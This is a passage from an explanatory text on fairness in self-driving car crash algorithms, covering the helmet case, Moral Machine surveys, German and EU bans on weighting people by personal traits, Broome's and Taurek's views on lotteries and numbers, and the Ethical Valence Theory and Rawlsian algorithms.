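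Judgements about vulnerability also enter the software before it compares any manoeuvres. A neural network that interprets camera images produces probabilities, and the software needs a rule for turning these into a decision about what is there. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Should AI See?* that the standard rule picks the most probable category, which treats every mistake as equally bad. If the network gives an 80 per cent probability that a patch of the image is empty road and a 20 per cent probability that it is a person, the standard rule picks road. But suppose overlooking a person is ten times as bad as braking for nothing. The expected loss from picking "road" is then 0.2 × 10, or 2, and that from picking "person" is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, so the car should behave as though somebody is there.

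Here treating errors equally is a poor way of giving people equal consideration, since a pedestrian has far more to lose from one kind of error than a passenger has from the other. But weighting the errors also has a drawback, because a car that never overlooked a person would keep braking for things that are not people. To set the weights, Chan and colleagues surveyed the public online between June 2019 and November 2020 and collected 5,045 judgements of how serious particular confusions would be. Participants who took the passenger's perspective gave significantly different answers from those who took the perspective of someone outside the car, and the differences affected how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a dangerous distance. The researchers neither recommend these weights nor advise against them.

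### The helmet case

Facts that predict harm can still lead to unfair decisions. In another of Lin's examples, a car is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmet makes little difference to the people in the car. The rider without a helmet is more likely to die, so a car that minimises injury steers towards the rider who took the precaution.

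Lin objects that this penalises responsible behaviour and may encourage riders to leave their helmets at home. To see how strong that incentive could be, suppose the impact kills 60 per cent of riders without helmets and 40 per cent of riders with them. The table gives each rider's risk of death in such an encounter, assuming that a car that minimises deaths chooses at random between equally protected riders.

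| Who wears a helmet | Car that minimises deaths | Car that ignores helmets and chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rider | 30% each | 30% each |
| One rider | 40% with the helmet, 0% without | 20% with the helmet, 30% without |
| Both riders | 20% each | 20% each |

If the car minimises deaths, each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other one does. Taking the helmet off reduces a rider's risk from 40 per cent to 30 if the other rider is bare-headed, and from 20 per cent to zero if the other wears a helmet. But if both riders go without helmets, each faces a 30 per cent risk instead of 20. A policy that saves the most lives in each encounter can therefore lead to more deaths once people adapt to it.

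In practice the incentive would be tiny, because such encounters are rare and a helmet protects its wearer in every other crash. An engineer could also reply that a policy that truly minimised deaths would account for any change in riders' habits. Yet the decision still seems unfair even if nobody's habits change, so the incentive cannot be the whole objection.

The policy is unfair because it takes the benefit of a helmet away from the rider who wore it and gives it to one who could have worn a helmet but did not. If neither rider had worn a helmet, both would have had a 30 per cent risk. Because one of them put a helmet on, that rider's risk rose to 40 per cent and the other's fell to zero. The same calculation would send cars towards heavy vehicles with good crash ratings, whose owners paid for their safety.

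This explains why the helmet case differs from that of the frail person, although the arithmetic is similar. A fit person whom the car hits because he is fit can also complain that he bore the danger. The greater risk to the frail person is a good answer to that complaint, because the frail person could not have chosen to be sturdier and fit people do not usually become fit as a precaution against cars. It is a weaker answer to the rider in the helmet, because the other rider could have reduced his own risk by wearing one. The answer would be better if a thief had just taken the other rider's helmet, but the car could not detect that.

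Ignoring helmets is a more plausible policy than aiming at the bare-headed rider. Some people think that rider deserves to be hit for being reckless, but with these figures the policy would kill sixty people in a hundred encounters, and it would turn a missing helmet into grounds for a possible death sentence. Ignoring helmets would kill fifty people in a hundred encounters, compared with forty if the car aimed at the helmeted rider. Fairness to the careful rider would therefore mean ten more deaths.

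The number of extra deaths from ignoring helmets depends on how well helmets work. If they reduced the risk of death from 60 per cent to 1, ignoring them would kill about thirty people in a hundred encounters instead of one. The careful rider would also have a much weaker complaint, because his helmet would have reduced his own risk from 30 per cent to 1 even though the car steered towards him. When the car steers towards the only rider with a helmet, the helmet leaves him worse off only if it reduces the risk of death in a collision by less than half. Protective equipment should therefore not count against people when it protects them modestly, but ignoring it would be hard to defend if it made them almost invulnerable.

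### What people prefer when researchers ask them

Researchers have asked the public which facts should count. The best-known attempt is an online game called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a self-driving car could not save everyone, and the player chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. A session had thirteen scenarios, which varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the potential victims. Because several factors varied at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method, to separate the effect of each.

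The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Weaker preferences favoured women over men, fit people over large ones and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. The players had chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any population. The game also never let players say that a trait should not count, which is the most serious limitation of the results as evidence about fairness.

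In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much that omission mattered. Their first study used samples from the United States and Britain that roughly matched each country's population. They assigned 1,129 people to a version with two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and 1,223 to a version that also let them treat both groups' lives equally. Among those given only two options, 87.7 per cent saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

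Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of that option, pointing out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had anticipated some of this in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), though 53.1 per cent wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. But as Awad and colleagues noted, the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

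The researchers also had their own unpublished data. After the game, players could set a slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant that the factor should make no difference. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for sex and fitness was the midpoint, while for age it favoured the young. The sliders clearly contradicted the game only on social status. Players had tended to save high-status characters, but when they could state a policy directly, they wanted status to make no difference. Each slider started near the preference the software had inferred from the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that users had moved, so the starting position is unlikely to explain the whole result.

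Paulo and colleagues replaced the vague third option with explicit rules. They gave 102 people nine scenarios, combining three pairs of victims (a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, a man and a woman) with three impartial rules (staying on course, choosing at random and alternating). Participants chose the impartial option 68 per cent of the time. They chose it more often when it meant staying on course (76 per cent) than when it meant choosing at random (67 per cent) or alternating (61 per cent). Their choices varied more with the victims than with the rule. They chose impartiality 90 per cent of the time when the victims differed in sex and 74 per cent when they differed in status, but only 41 per cent when they differed in age.

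The results for age show how much depends on the question:

| Study | Participants | Option that ignored age | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | 1,223 | Treat the lives of both groups equally | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | 843 | Decide without considering personal features | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 102 | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% |

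The last sample is small, and the studies differ in other respects, so the wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, opposition to using sex or status is consistent across these methods, at least when people can express it, while there is no stable majority on age.

### Whether a majority can answer the complaint

Suppose that a car kills an eighty-year-old man because its policy favours the young, and its makers tell his family that most people wanted that policy. Awad and colleagues do not claim that this would be a sufficient answer. They accept that public preference need not be the main basis for policy, but argue that people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars that follow ethical rules they dislike. If self-driving cars save lives, losing public support for them would lead to more deaths, so preferences matter because of their effects.

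This is a good reason for policymakers to know what people want. It fails as a justification to the person who loses, because it would justify a prejudice equally well. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not have shown that anyone wanted to share the road with racist cars. Some of the choices people actually made are also hard to defend. Goodall, quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, mentions that they prioritized dogs over criminals.

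A preference about whom cars should spare also differs from a complaint. Most people who want cars to spare the young are not asking for protection for themselves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people should get "external" preferences, and argued that counting them gives some people's interests more weight merely because third parties favour those people. Contractualists also exclude external preferences, because they count only personal objections. A child does have a personal complaint against a policy that ignores age, and the makers have to compare it with the old man's, but sympathy from survey respondents doesn't make the child's complaint stronger.

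Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, makes the related point that surveys can show how people judge but not which judgments are justified. He discusses a proposal by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane to combine public preferences with established moral theories after screening out preferences that reflect bias. Paulo and Kirchmair recommend this method for regulating self-driving cars. Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair say little about how to balance public preferences against the theories, which matters most when the two conflict over a popular policy.

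A majority vote is a fair way to choose between acceptable policies, though it can't make a policy acceptable. Staying on course and choosing at random are both impartial, and there may be no decisive reason to prefer one. If either could be justified to everyone affected, a society would still have to pick one, and the popularity of staying on course could then properly count.

### The legal bans and their cost

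German and European law forbids the uses of personal characteristics that worry people most. Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission's 2017 report prohibits distinguishing between people in unavoidable accidents by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Awad and colleagues observe that this rule conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine. They warn that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

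The Commission's report only made recommendations, but it helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The Act added Section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. This section requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm and to give human life the highest priority. When the system cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not give any further weight to personal characteristics. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the 2021 Act's approach to moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". The ban on weighting resembles impartiality in Gert's sense, since it excludes certain reasons without specifying which person the car should protect.

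The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, contained much the same ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. They also prohibited cars from putting the protection of people inside above that of people outside, which rules out the policy von Hugo announced for Mercedes. Under the same rules, a car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. That is compatible with the ban if vulnerability means being on foot or on a bicycle, but harder to reconcile with it if vulnerability includes being old and frail.

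The bans exist mainly because weighting people by personal characteristics would officially treat some lives as worth less than others. Such a policy could be justified to a person it endangered only by their lower rank, not by a comparable risk or by conduct they could have avoided. This reasoning fits the constitutional court's refusal to let the state sacrifice innocent people for others. The policy would also be hard to apply accurately. Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, social status or gender, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Cars would often misjudge who someone was, and preventing these errors might require them to identify strangers from databases. Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat lives as equal in practice by not detecting these features.

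But ignoring a trait is not always neutral. In the case of the fit and frail people, a car that ignores frailty and chooses at random causes twenty-five deaths in a hundred cases instead of ten, and frail people bear four-fifths of the danger. The reasons for the bans hardly apply here, because using frailty to predict an injury does not rank the frail person's life above anyone else's. The practical reason still applies to some extent, because a camera might detect a walking frame but not brittle bones, and a system that inferred frailty from grey hair would make many mistakes.

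The drawbacks of the bans therefore depend on how broadly one reads them. In ordinary driving, a car that sees a child near the kerb should slow down more than it would for an adult, who is less likely to run out. The passengers lose a few seconds and nobody else faces a greater risk. Rule 9 and section 1e concern unavoidable dangers, so they should not prevent this. They also should not stop engineers from recording the age and size of people in test data, because without these records nobody could find out whether the car detects some people less well.

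The wording matters more in an unavoidable accident. Rule 9 names physical constitution, so it appears to forbid a car from considering frailty, even to predict death. Section 1e forbids weighting, but estimating a person's chance of survival is arguably not weighting that person's life. Neither clearly covers a motorcycle helmet, which is equipment and not a personal characteristic, so the rules as written may permit the decision in Lin's example. A better rule would forbid any ranking of lives and would normally stop the car from counting precautions people take for their own safety. It would let the car predict injuries from conditions people did not choose, provided its sensors could recognise those conditions reliably. Under that rule, a car could steer away from a person with a walking frame but could not steer towards a rider merely because a helmet made that rider somewhat less likely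 to die.

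## Competing claims, numbers of people and lotteries

A car whose policy ranks nobody's life above anyone else's may still be unable to protect everyone. Philosophers often describe such conflicts in terms of claims. A person has a claim to protection when somebody owes them that protection. A manufacturer may also have a reason to reduce the total number of deaths, but it doesn't owe a lower total to any particular pedestrian, so no pedestrian has a claim to one.

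### Broome's theory of fairness

The philosopher John Broome based his theory of fairness on claims. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, claims require people to satisfy them and to do so in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement is one of fairness. Fairness is therefore comparative, so nobody can judge whether a doctor treated one patient fairly without knowing how she treated the others.

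Suppose the doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. If she gives it to one of them, she treats equal claims unequally. She would be perfectly fair only if she gave it to neither. Broome does not recommend this, because saving a patient does enough good to outweigh the unfairness. Similarly, if a car must hit at least one of two people, hitting both would be perfectly fair but plainly wrong. Broome can say that it is both fair and wrong because he treats fairness as one moral reason among several.

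One objection to Broome's standard is that it makes fairness too easy to achieve. Piller imagines marking every student's essay by throwing dice. The students all have the same claim to proper marking and he ignores all their claims equally, so by Broome's standard he is fair. Piller replies that the students can complain of injustice, and that we still need a separate word for complaints about how someone is treated compared with others. A manufacturer that fitted all its cars with poor brakes might also treat everyone on the road equally. People's complaint would be about the danger itself, which Broome's principle does not cover.

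When people have claims to something divisible, such as grain, they can each take a share. Half a donor heart is no use to anyone, so Broome proposes a lottery. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes the rule as a formula, which for a single indivisible good comes to:

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all the claims

If Ann's claim to the heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, she should have a two-thirds chance of getting it and he should have a one-third chance. Broome calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Piller thinks this phrase has misled many readers into treating a chance of a heart as a small share of it, when in fact Bryant gets nothing if he loses. On Piller's reading, the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, because it treats the two claims proportionately until the draw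 and unequally afterwards.

Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries when claims differ greatly. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much, a weighted lottery would give him roughly one chance in a thousand of getting it, and Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk. Piller answers by comparing two kinds of unfairness. If two people have worked on a task, only one can go home early, and their claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, sending the first person home without a lottery deprives the second of a 49 per cent chance, whereas a lottery risks satisfying a claim that is only slightly weaker. Here the lottery seems fairer. If the ratio is 90 to 10, skipping the lottery deprives the second person of only a 10 per cent chance, but holding it might reward someone who did a ninth as much work.

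Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair only when claims are similar in strength, and he quotes Broome recommending lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal". This restriction makes the theory more believable than the bare formula but harder to program, because somebody has to judge which claims count as roughly equal.

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. Losing an arm is worse than losing a finger, but it is hard to say how many times worse. Sharadin replies that the formula needs only the ratio between claims, which is obvious when two people would both die. He adds that a theory of fairness can include a rule for using the strengths of claims without including a method for measuring them. That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to set the weights. Piller suggests that if "much worse"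 fits a range of weights, say from 75 to 98 per cent for the person who would lose an arm, one could pick a number from the range at random and use it in the lottery.

### One person against five

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either five people or one. As Lawlor retells it in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, one person, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek denied that anyone has to and said he would toss a coin.

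According to *A New Taurek Problem*, Taurek's reason was partly that there is no impersonal point of view from which five deaths are worse than one. None of the six would lose more than his or her own life. His other reason was respect for each person. *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka, 2000) explains that, for Taurek, we show equal concern for all six only if each has an equal and positive chance of rescue. A rule of saving the greater number gives David no chance.

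The table compares a coin toss with saving the five and with a lottery in which each of the six people has one ticket.

| Procedure | David's chance of survival | Chance of survival for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Draw one of six tickets | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1.67 |

Tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five leads to one death half the time and five deaths the other half, an average of three. The average rises as the larger group grows, and Taurek would still have tossed the coin with hundreds of people on one side. With five hundred, the expected number of deaths would be about 250, compared with one if the larger group were saved.

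Taurek would not accept that total as an objection, since he denied that deaths add up. But his argument from equal concern can be challenged without adding up deaths. Compared with saving the five, tossing a coin raises David's chance of survival by fifty percentage points and lowers each of the others' chances by the same amount. Each of the five could therefore object to the coin toss as strongly as David could object to saving the five without one. Taurek also has to assume that equal chances matter in themselves, even when they make more people worse off than better off.

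Taurek's view also has a problem with consistency. *Don't Count on Taurek* describes an argument by Otsuka that scepticism about numbers, combined with another plausible moral principle, leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose saving David is exactly as good as saving Beth, and exactly as good as saving both Beth and Carl. Then saving Beth and Carl should be no better than saving Beth alone, which is absurd. Taurek could reply that he tosses a coin because the options can't be compared, not because they are equally good. But he would then have to explain why people should use a coin to choose between options they can't compare.

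Scanlon, whose contractualism allows people to object only on their own behalf, tried to justify saving the larger group without adding up deaths. If a rescuer can save either David or Beth, their claims balance, so she may toss a coin. If Carl could be saved along with Beth and the rescuer still tosses a coin, she does what she would have done without him, and he can complain that she has given his life no weight. To answer him, she has to let his claim break the tie. The same reasoning covers five people against one, because the claim of one of the five balances David's and each of the other four can make Carl's complaint.

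Otsuka objects that Carl's claim tips the balance only in combination with Beth's, because on its own it just ties with David's. Scanlon seems to have counted the claims of a group after promising to consider people one at a time. He could reply that Carl speaks only for himself when he points out that Beth's and David's claims already balance. Even so, Carl's complaint shows only that his presence should make some difference. A lottery with one ticket each would also achieve that, since adding Carl's ticket lowers David's chance from a half to a third.

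The tie-breaker also applies only when claims are equally strong, which is a problem for autonomous cars because the risks they compare may differ slightly. Suppose one person faces a 90 per cent risk of death and each of five others faces 85 per cent. None of the five has as strong a claim as the one, so the tie-breaker, strictly applied, doesn't support protecting them, even though doing so would prevent more than four expected deaths and protecting the one would prevent 0.9. Scanlon's defenders have to treat nearly equal claims as equal, so they too have to decide how large a difference to ignore.

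In the six-ticket lottery, which Jens Timmermann calls the individualist lottery, David gets the drug if his ticket is drawn, and the other five all get it if any of theirs is drawn. With *n* people against one, the expected number of deaths is 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which stays below two however large the group is. Giving David a ticket therefore adds less than one expected death compared with saving the larger group outright. But this average includes the rare draws that David wins. Against five hundred people, he would have a 1 in 501 chance of winning, and if he won, all five hundred would die because he had been given that chance. It would be hard to justify this to their families as something equal respect required.

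The lottery is not clearly fair either. Each of the six people has one ticket, but any of five tickets saves each member of the larger group, so their chances are very unequal. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that only a coin toss is fair here and rejects three other procedures that Frances Kamm had defended as fair. Yet he thinks the rescuer should save the five without a toss, because the good of saving them overrides the unfairness to David. Lawlor also denies that we must choose between caring about numbers and caring about equal chances.

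So fairness does not forbid saving five people instead of David, even if he has a legitimate complaint about having no chance. Tossing a coin to answer that complaint would add two expected deaths, which is too many. The verdict is less obvious when the groups are nearly the same size. If ten people are on one side and eleven on the other, a coin toss adds only half an expected death and gives ten people a chance they would otherwise lack. Scanlon's argument still requires saving the eleven. The coin toss might be better on Broome's theory, and that seems right to anyone who gives fairness much weight.

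### Whether a car should choose at random

These arguments are about rescue, but a car that swerves away from five people and into one hits that person rather than just failing to save them. Many people who would give the drug to the five think that running someone over is different. The arguments apply most directly when the car has no neutral course, such as when an obstacle forces it left or right and there are people on both sides.

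Suppose again that the car at the junction could only brake, with a 24 per cent risk to the pedestrian, or swerve, with an 18 per cent risk to the cyclist. If those risks measure the strength of their claims to protection, Broome's formula gives the pedestrian a 24/42, or 57 per cent, chance of being protected. The software would therefore swerve with a probability of 57 per cent and otherwise brake. Before the draw, the pedestrian and the cyclist would each face a risk of about 10.3 per cent, and the passenger a risk of about 1.6 per cent. These figures compare well even with hitting the barrier, which gives the passenger a 12 per cent risk and has a higher total. A lottery can distribute risk in a way that no single row of the junction table does.

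The equality lasts only until the software makes the draw. After that, either the pedestrian has a 24 per cent risk or the cyclist has an 18 per cent risk, and the other is safe. If the cyclist dies, the makers can truthfully tell his family that he had the same risk as the pedestrian before the draw and that the software did not value his life less. They cannot explain why the draw went against him. Some families might find this easier to accept than a judgement about his worth, but others might be appalled that a random number decided it.

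A fixed rule can perhaps provide equal chances without a random number, but only between people who are equally likely to be in each position on the road. If one pedestrian is in a car's lane, another is beside it, and the car always stays in its lane, the rule gives them equal chances provided that each was equally likely to be the one in the lane. Similarly, a coin tossed yesterday is as fair as one tossed today if nobody knew the result when they agreed to use it. But people's positions on the road aren't random. Cyclists usually ride near the edge, so a rule of swerving towards the edge would repeatedly endanger them.

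A fixed rule can be better than a random choice because it is predictable. Suppose that a car will head for one of two people, and has a 40 per cent chance of killing that person if nobody can tell which way it will go. If everyone knows that it will stay in its lane, the person ahead sometimes jumps clear, and the risk falls to 30 per cent. Choosing between the two people at random, with equal odds, gives each a 20 per cent risk of being killed. Under the fixed rule, someone who is equally likely to be in the lane or beside it has a 15 per cent risk, so both people should prefer the rule before they know where they will be. The random choice would be better for one of them only if that person had more than a two-thirds chance of being in the lane.

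Randomness also complicates testing, because the same situation can produce different manoeuvres. Engineers could have the car record the random number it drew, which would let investigators tell a random choice from a malfunction but wouldn't help a pedestrian trying to jump clear. If Davnall is right that an emergency stop is the best response in such cases, a car will seldom have two equally good options to draw lots between. Randomness therefore seems worth its drawbacks only when claims are close and a fixed rule would keep endangering the same kind of road user.

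### Scharding's proposal to recognise everyone's interests

Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, considers four policies for a car that cannot avoid killing somebody: kill fewer people, protect the passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, or recognise everyone's interests. She defends the last. Philosophers discussing the original trolley problem often assume that it is right to kill one person to save five. Scharding's "new trolley problem" is to explain the opposite intuition, that it is wrong to kill a smaller group instead of a larger one solely because of the numbers. She argues that doing so disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. Cars using her algorithm would probably kill fewer people, but not because of the numbers alone.

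The lottery with one ticket per person fits that description. It saves the larger group most of the time, while the single person's interests still affect the result. It also has the same weakness, because a car that used it to choose between saving one person and saving five would kill the five in one case in six, on average. The car's makers would then have to explain to five families that they used the lottery to recognise another person's interests.

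Scharding's argument is strongest against a designer who considers only the total. It does not refute Scanlon, who would protect the five because each of them could object to a policy that ignores their presence. If his argument works, a car could protect the larger group every time without treating the single person as a mere number. Scharding would have to show that denying that person a chance is disrespectful in itself, and the objections to Taurek also apply to that claim.

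### The Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents a working algorithm for handling competing claims, called the Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim on the car's behaviour, which is stronger the more seriously a collision would injure them. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect someone like them. A "moral profile" determines how the car combines claims and valences.

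In normal driving, the car has to avoid endangering its passengers, avoid endangering other road users, and obey traffic rules. The algorithm starts ethical deliberation only in a dilemma, when every available manoeuvre breaks at least one of these requirements.

First it ranks the road users. In the researchers' example, which draws on the Moral Machine results, young pedestrians come first, then pedestrians over 65, young people in vehicles, people over 65 in vehicles, other adults on foot and other adults in vehicles. A group ranks higher if it contains more people from the high categories.

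It then estimates the harm to each road user with the formula

harm = *c* × Δ*v*

where Δ*v* is the change in the person's velocity during the collision, in metres per second, and *c* represents their vulnerability. In the worked example, *c* is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a serious injury. The researchers count a risk as severe when Δ*v* passes a threshold, which is 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for people in a head-on collision between vehicles. Because a manoeuvre may not go as planned, the algorithm also weights each possible harm by its probability. The intended result has a probability of 80 per cent, and the car may end up in either neighbouring position with a probability of 10 per cent each.

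The last step depends on the profile. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless the risk to its own passengers is severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe.

Evans and colleagues apply both profiles to a car carrying a young person and two adults. The car can drive straight into a young pedestrian, swerve left into a vehicle carrying a young and an old person, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own passengers have the lowest.

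| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, all three collisions count as severe, so under the altruistic profile the car switches to protecting its passengers. Hitting the pedestrian would do them no harm, while hitting the other vehicle would give them a harm score of 8.77 and hitting the wall 15.80. Allowing for the chance that the manoeuvre goes wrong, their expected harm from driving straight on is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80, or 2.46, the lowest of the three options. Under the egoistic profile, the car switches the other way and drives into the wall.

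The "altruistic" car therefore hits the pedestrian at the more dangerous of the two speeds and spares the pedestrian at the less dangerous one. This happens because each profile minimises harm to only one party at a time and switches to the other party at a threshold. The researchers acknowledge that a profile could instead minimise some combination of the two harms. The estimates are also rough. A pedestrian hit at 14.1 metres per second has a score of 15.7, almost the same as the score for passengers who hit a wall at 14.2, even though the car gives the passengers some protection. Evans and colleagues call their way of setting *c* imperfect but sufficient for the example.

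### Whether ranking claims by social valence is fair

A valence is not a claim in Broome's sense, because strangers' approval of protecting a type of person does not mean that anyone owes people of that type more protection. Giving valences priority over claims can defeat the purpose of considering claims at all. Suppose that the passengers are in no serious danger and the car has two options. The first gives a young pedestrian an expected harm of 2 and leaves an adult pedestrian unharmed. The second reduces the young pedestrian's expected harm to 1 but gives the adult an expected harm of 12. Under risk-averse altruism, the car takes the second option because that minimises harm to the young pedestrian, who has the highest valence. Broome insisted that even weaker claims should get some satisfaction, but here the car gives no weight to the adult's claim, even though it is the stronger one.

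Evans and colleagues say contractualist restrictions stop their theory from adding different people's claims together. But the algorithm still takes numbers into account when it ranks groups, because a group ranks higher if it has more members from the favoured categories. Five people might or might not outrank one person, depending on their ages, which is difficult to defend whether or not one thinks the number of people should matter.

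The researchers acknowledge that their theory "quite clearly discriminates between different road users" and that the German ban on using personal features would leave only broad categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. They also warn that age can enter the calculation twice, as a predictor of injury and as a mark of social value. They still use valences, arguing that people will not adopt cars whose decisions they dislike, but this gives the adult pedestrian no reason to accept a lower rank.

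Restricting valences to physical vulnerability would remove the worst of the unfairness, but it would also make them largely redundant. If pedestrians rank above passengers because a collision injures them more, a good estimate of harm already accounts for that. A crude ranking can also misjudge vulnerability. In the researchers' example, a 66-year-old passenger ranks above a 64-year-old pedestrian, even though the pedestrian has no seat belt or bodywork for protection.

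The car's relationship with its passengers is a more plausible reason to give them special treatment. Evans and colleagues suggest that passengers expect some partiality because the car acts on their behalf. If that expectation has any moral force, it is because the manufacturer or operator owes the passengers something. It would then count as one of the competing claims, regardless of public opinion. But it might not justify putting people outside the car in greater danger, since they never agreed to the arrangement.

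When road users have equal valences, the theory already requires the car to protect whoever would suffer the most serious harm, subject to the moral profile. If every road user had the same valence, the car in the example with two pedestrians would protect the adult.

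## Ways of sharing risk among the people affected

Even a car that ranks nobody has to turn several people's risks into a single choice. At the junction, every manoeuvre gives the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passenger a particular set of risks, so the software needs some way of comparing one set with another. If the three people's risks are r₁, r₂ and r₃, it could use any of these measures:

- the total: r₁ + r₂ + r₃
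- the differences: |r₁ − r₂| + |r₁ − r₃| + |r₂ − r₃|
- the highest risk: whichever of r₁, r₂ and r₃ is largest

The upright bars mean that a difference counts as positive whichever person has the higher risk. The total is the expected number of deaths. The sum of the differences is zero if everyone has the same risk and grows as people's risks move apart. The highest risk depends only on the person in most danger. The table gives the results for the junction case, with 24 per cent written as 0.24.

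| Manoeuvre | Total | Differences | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Hit the barrier | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spin across the road | 0.39 | 0 | 0.13 |

The car swerves if it minimises the total risk, hits the barrier if it minimises the highest risk, and spins if it minimises the differences in risk between people. With these figures, braking is not the best option by any measure, although Davnall would expect it to be with realistic figures.

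### Equality and levelling down

The spin gives all three people the same risk, but each of them would be safer if the car hit the barrier, so none of them could ask for the spin for their own sake. This illustrates what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, there is something good about making better-off people as badly off as everyone else, even when nobody gains.

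Egalitarians usually reply that equality is only one value among several. They can say that the spin is fairer and still wrong, much as Broome says that giving the drug to neither patient would be perfectly fair and wrong. To build that reply into software, engineers would need to give equality a weight, *w*, and have the car minimise

total + *w* × differences

If *w* is zero, the car swerves. At *w* = 1/6, swerving and hitting the barrier both score 0.26, and above that the car hits the barrier. At *w* = 1.25, hitting the barrier and spinning both score 0.39, and above that the car spins. The weight represents how much extra total risk the car's makers will accept to reduce the differences. Hitting the barrier instead of swerving adds 0.04 to the total and removes 0.24 from the differences, so the car hits the barrier only if its makers will accept one extra point of total risk to remove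 six points of difference.

At the junction, the car hits the barrier with any weight between 1/6 and 1.25, but a weight in that range can be too high in other situations. Suppose one manoeuvre puts the first of three people at no risk and the other two at a 10 per cent risk each. A second manoeuvre differs only in giving the first person a 5 per cent risk, so it is worse for that person and better for nobody. Yet it reduces the sum of the differences between people's risks from 0.20 to 0.10, while raising the total risk only from 0.20 to 0.25, so a car with any weight above 1/2 would choose it.

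For three people, the general limit on the weight given to differences is 1/2. Making the safest person one point safer lowers the total risk by one point but widens two differences by one point each, so with a larger weight, the software can score the improvement as a loss. For *n* people, the same change widens *n* − 1 differences, so the limit is 1/(*n* − 1).

Engineers could avoid levelling down altogether by giving weight to the highest risk instead of the differences between people's risks. If one manoeuvre is worse for everyone than another, its total risk and its highest risk are both higher, so the car would never choose it. At the junction, the car would switch from swerving to hitting the barrier once the highest risk had a weight of 2/3, and no weight would make it spin. The passenger has the most to complain about if the car hits the barrier, but engineers could give the fairly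 direct answer that any other manoeuvre would have put somebody in more danger than the passenger was in.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed basing the decision entirely on the risk to the person in most danger. He drew on *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what position he or she will occupy. The officials who asked walkers to forget that they were walkers used a similar device, but they assumed that a person behind the veil would look at the average risk. Rawls argued that people would instead follow a rule known as maximin, making the worst position as good as possible because any of them might end up in it.

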